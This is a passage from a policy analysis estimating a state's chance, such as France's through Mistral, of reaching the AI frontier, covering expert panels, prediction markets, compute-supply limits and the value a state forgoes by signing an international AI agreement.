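France's odds vary by a factor of more than forty across the table, though none of the table's assumptions is extreme. Europe 2031's forecast suggests that reaching the upper end would take an exceptional effort. In that forecast, France has 37% of Europe's 21 gigawatts in 2031, or 2.1% of the world total. If the leading developer then had a fifth of the world's compute, all the AI data centres in France together would have about a tenth as much as that developer. Mistral would reach the threshold only by using nearly all of France's AI data centres, including those that foreign companies own. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, building that much capacity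 would cost almost $300 billion.

### Expert judgement and scenarios

Experts can consider factors that the chain leaves out, such as the quality of a research team or a government's willingness to keep paying. But they often express their conclusions in words rather than numbers. Woodward and Rogoyski's judgement that no other state is "credibly" on a path to independent capability could mean a chance of 5% or of 0.1%. Independent capability is also a stricter standard than being within a year of the frontier, since even the United States and China, they note, depend on foreign factories and machines.

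A structured panel can turn such judgements into numbers. The IAPS workshop used a procedure called IDEA, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Six professional forecasters and five policy experts studied comparable cases, including the computer and the atomic bomb. They estimated the probability that an American government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming the first such system came from the United States by 2035. Their estimates averaged 34%. The forecasters alone averaged 28%, so the experts must have averaged about 41% if all eleven counted equally. The experts may have given higher estimates because they know more about the subject, or because they overrate the importance of what they study.

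A panel estimating a state's odds could follow the same steps. Its members would first agree on the event they are forecasting and look at earlier attempts to catch up in expensive technologies, such as airliners, satellites and advanced chips. They would then privately estimate the probability of each link in the chain, compare reasons, revise their estimates and combine them. Separate estimates for each link would show whether the members disagree about chips or about people.

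Small probabilities are hard to combine because the result can depend heavily on the type of average. If three experts estimate 0.1%, 1% and 10%, their ordinary average is 3.7%, almost entirely because of the third expert, but their geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 1%.

Thin prediction markets are worse. *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* is a play-money market with 24 traders on which country or bloc will first grow by more than 30% a year because of AI. Singapore trades at 6% and South Korea at 1.2%, although South Korea has far more notable models. This may partly be because the market is about economic growth rather than building frontier AI, and a small economy's growth rate can jump more easily. But traders also have little reason to correct a small price. Somebody who thinks Singapore's chance is almost zero can earn only about 6% by betting against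 it, and may have to wait until 2070 to collect.

Forecasters' record on AI gives only limited reason to trust predictions about which states will reach the frontier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for five benchmarks related to AI research. Those forecasts looked one year ahead along existing trends, whereas a state's entry to the frontier would break a trend. Longer forecasts now look inaccurate. In Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025), 23 forecasters predicted how much more training compute the largest model from non-authoritarian countries would use than the largest from authoritarian ones. Their median was 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2% of a 2026 flagship training run. It could still prove right, but only if the two sides' largest runs became almost equal.

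Scenario models replace a panel's intuition with explicit assumptions. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, map how accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers limit one another. A state that solves its chip shortage soon runs into another limit, and each shortage takes a different time to fix. They therefore expect a state's AI capabilities to grow along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then more slowly. This is a reason not to assume that a state that achieved fourfold growth in one year will keep up that pace for four. Their model is qualitative and gives no probabilities.

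Europe 2031's model gives numbers for one path, and the
report acknowledges that companies may never build some of the data centres it includes. To get a probability from such a model, an analyst would run it thousands of times with different completion rates, growth rates and export rules, then count how often the state reaches the threshold. The result would depend on how widely the analyst varied those inputs, which is the same problem as choosing the yearly spread.

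### Why small probabilities are fragile

For a state far below the threshold, the result depends most on the yearly spread and on how fast the state's compute grows relative to the leader's. With the three-tenths threshold, lowering the spread from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the chance of having enough compute by a factor of 12, and raising the leader's growth from 2.5-fold to fourfold cuts it by a factor of 10. Halving the chance of success given enough compute halves the result, but this input has the least evidence behind it, and reasonable estimates could range from 5% to 50%.

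Small probabilities come from the tail of the curve, so a slight change in the curve's width or position makes a large proportional difference to them. A change in width that cuts France's chance from 1.9% to 0.15% would barely move a 50% chance.

The formula's very small probabilities are not meaningful. Suppose France lost access to new chips, so that Mistral kept its 34,500 H100e while the leader's fleet grew 3.3-fold a year. The formula would then give Mistral about a 1 in 200,000 chance of having a tenth of the leader's fleet in four years. The true chance is surely higher, because smuggling, a change in American policy or a mistake in the model is far more likely than that. A reasonable estimate for such a case would be "well under 1%".

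The supply of chips limits these estimates. Europe 2031 projects that all countries other than the United States and China will together have about 16% of the world's compute by around 2031. If the leading developer had 20%, a tenth of its compute would be 2% of the world total, so at most eight of these countries could each have that much. If only chips owned by domestic companies count, and their share is the 19–44% that Richardson and colleagues found for AI data-centre projects, the maximum falls to between one and three. If each had a 20% chance of success, the expected number of successful states would be between 0.3 and 0.7, which is an average chance of 2–5% across fifteen ambitious governments.

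Even this average is generous, because it assumes that each successful state gives all its domestic chips to one developer. More states could succeed if the leading developer were smaller. Still, if fifteen governments each believed they had a 20% chance, most of them would have to be wrong.

States may overstate their odds. Officials can count announced chips as installed ones, or foreign-owned data centres as their own. According to the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. A government that started with almost nothing may also assume that its first year's growth rate will last for many years. The people who prepare the estimate often want the budget that goes with it, and companies selling chips and data centres have no reason to correct an overestimate.

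### What the state gives up

With a probability in hand, a state can calculate what it would lose by signing an agreement:

forgone value = probability of success × value of success

The value of success is how much better off the state would be with its own frontier model than under the agreement. The difference is smaller if members share access to AI. Suppose a government values success at $1 trillion. If its chance of success is 1%, signing gives up an expected $10 billion, roughly the cost of a single data centre that Mistral and its partners plan to build. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $50 billion.

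If France thought that refusing to sign carried a 50% risk of losing access to American chips, and that it would have almost no chance without them, its odds would fall from 1.9% to about 1%. The value it would forgo by signing would also halve. A state that was sure of its chip supply whether or not it signed would use the full figure.

A government unsure of its chance of success should take the arithmetic mean of the plausible estimates, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If it considers 0.15% and 6.8% equally plausible, it should act as if its chance were about 3.5%. Nearly all of that comes from the optimistic estimate, so the assumptions behind that estimate are the most important to check.

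Other parties to the negotiation should also inspect these assumptions. A somewhat higher growth rate or a wider spread is enough to raise the estimated probability from 1% to 5%, and either is easy to defend. That increase multiplies by five both the value the state would forgo by signing and the compensation it can claim.
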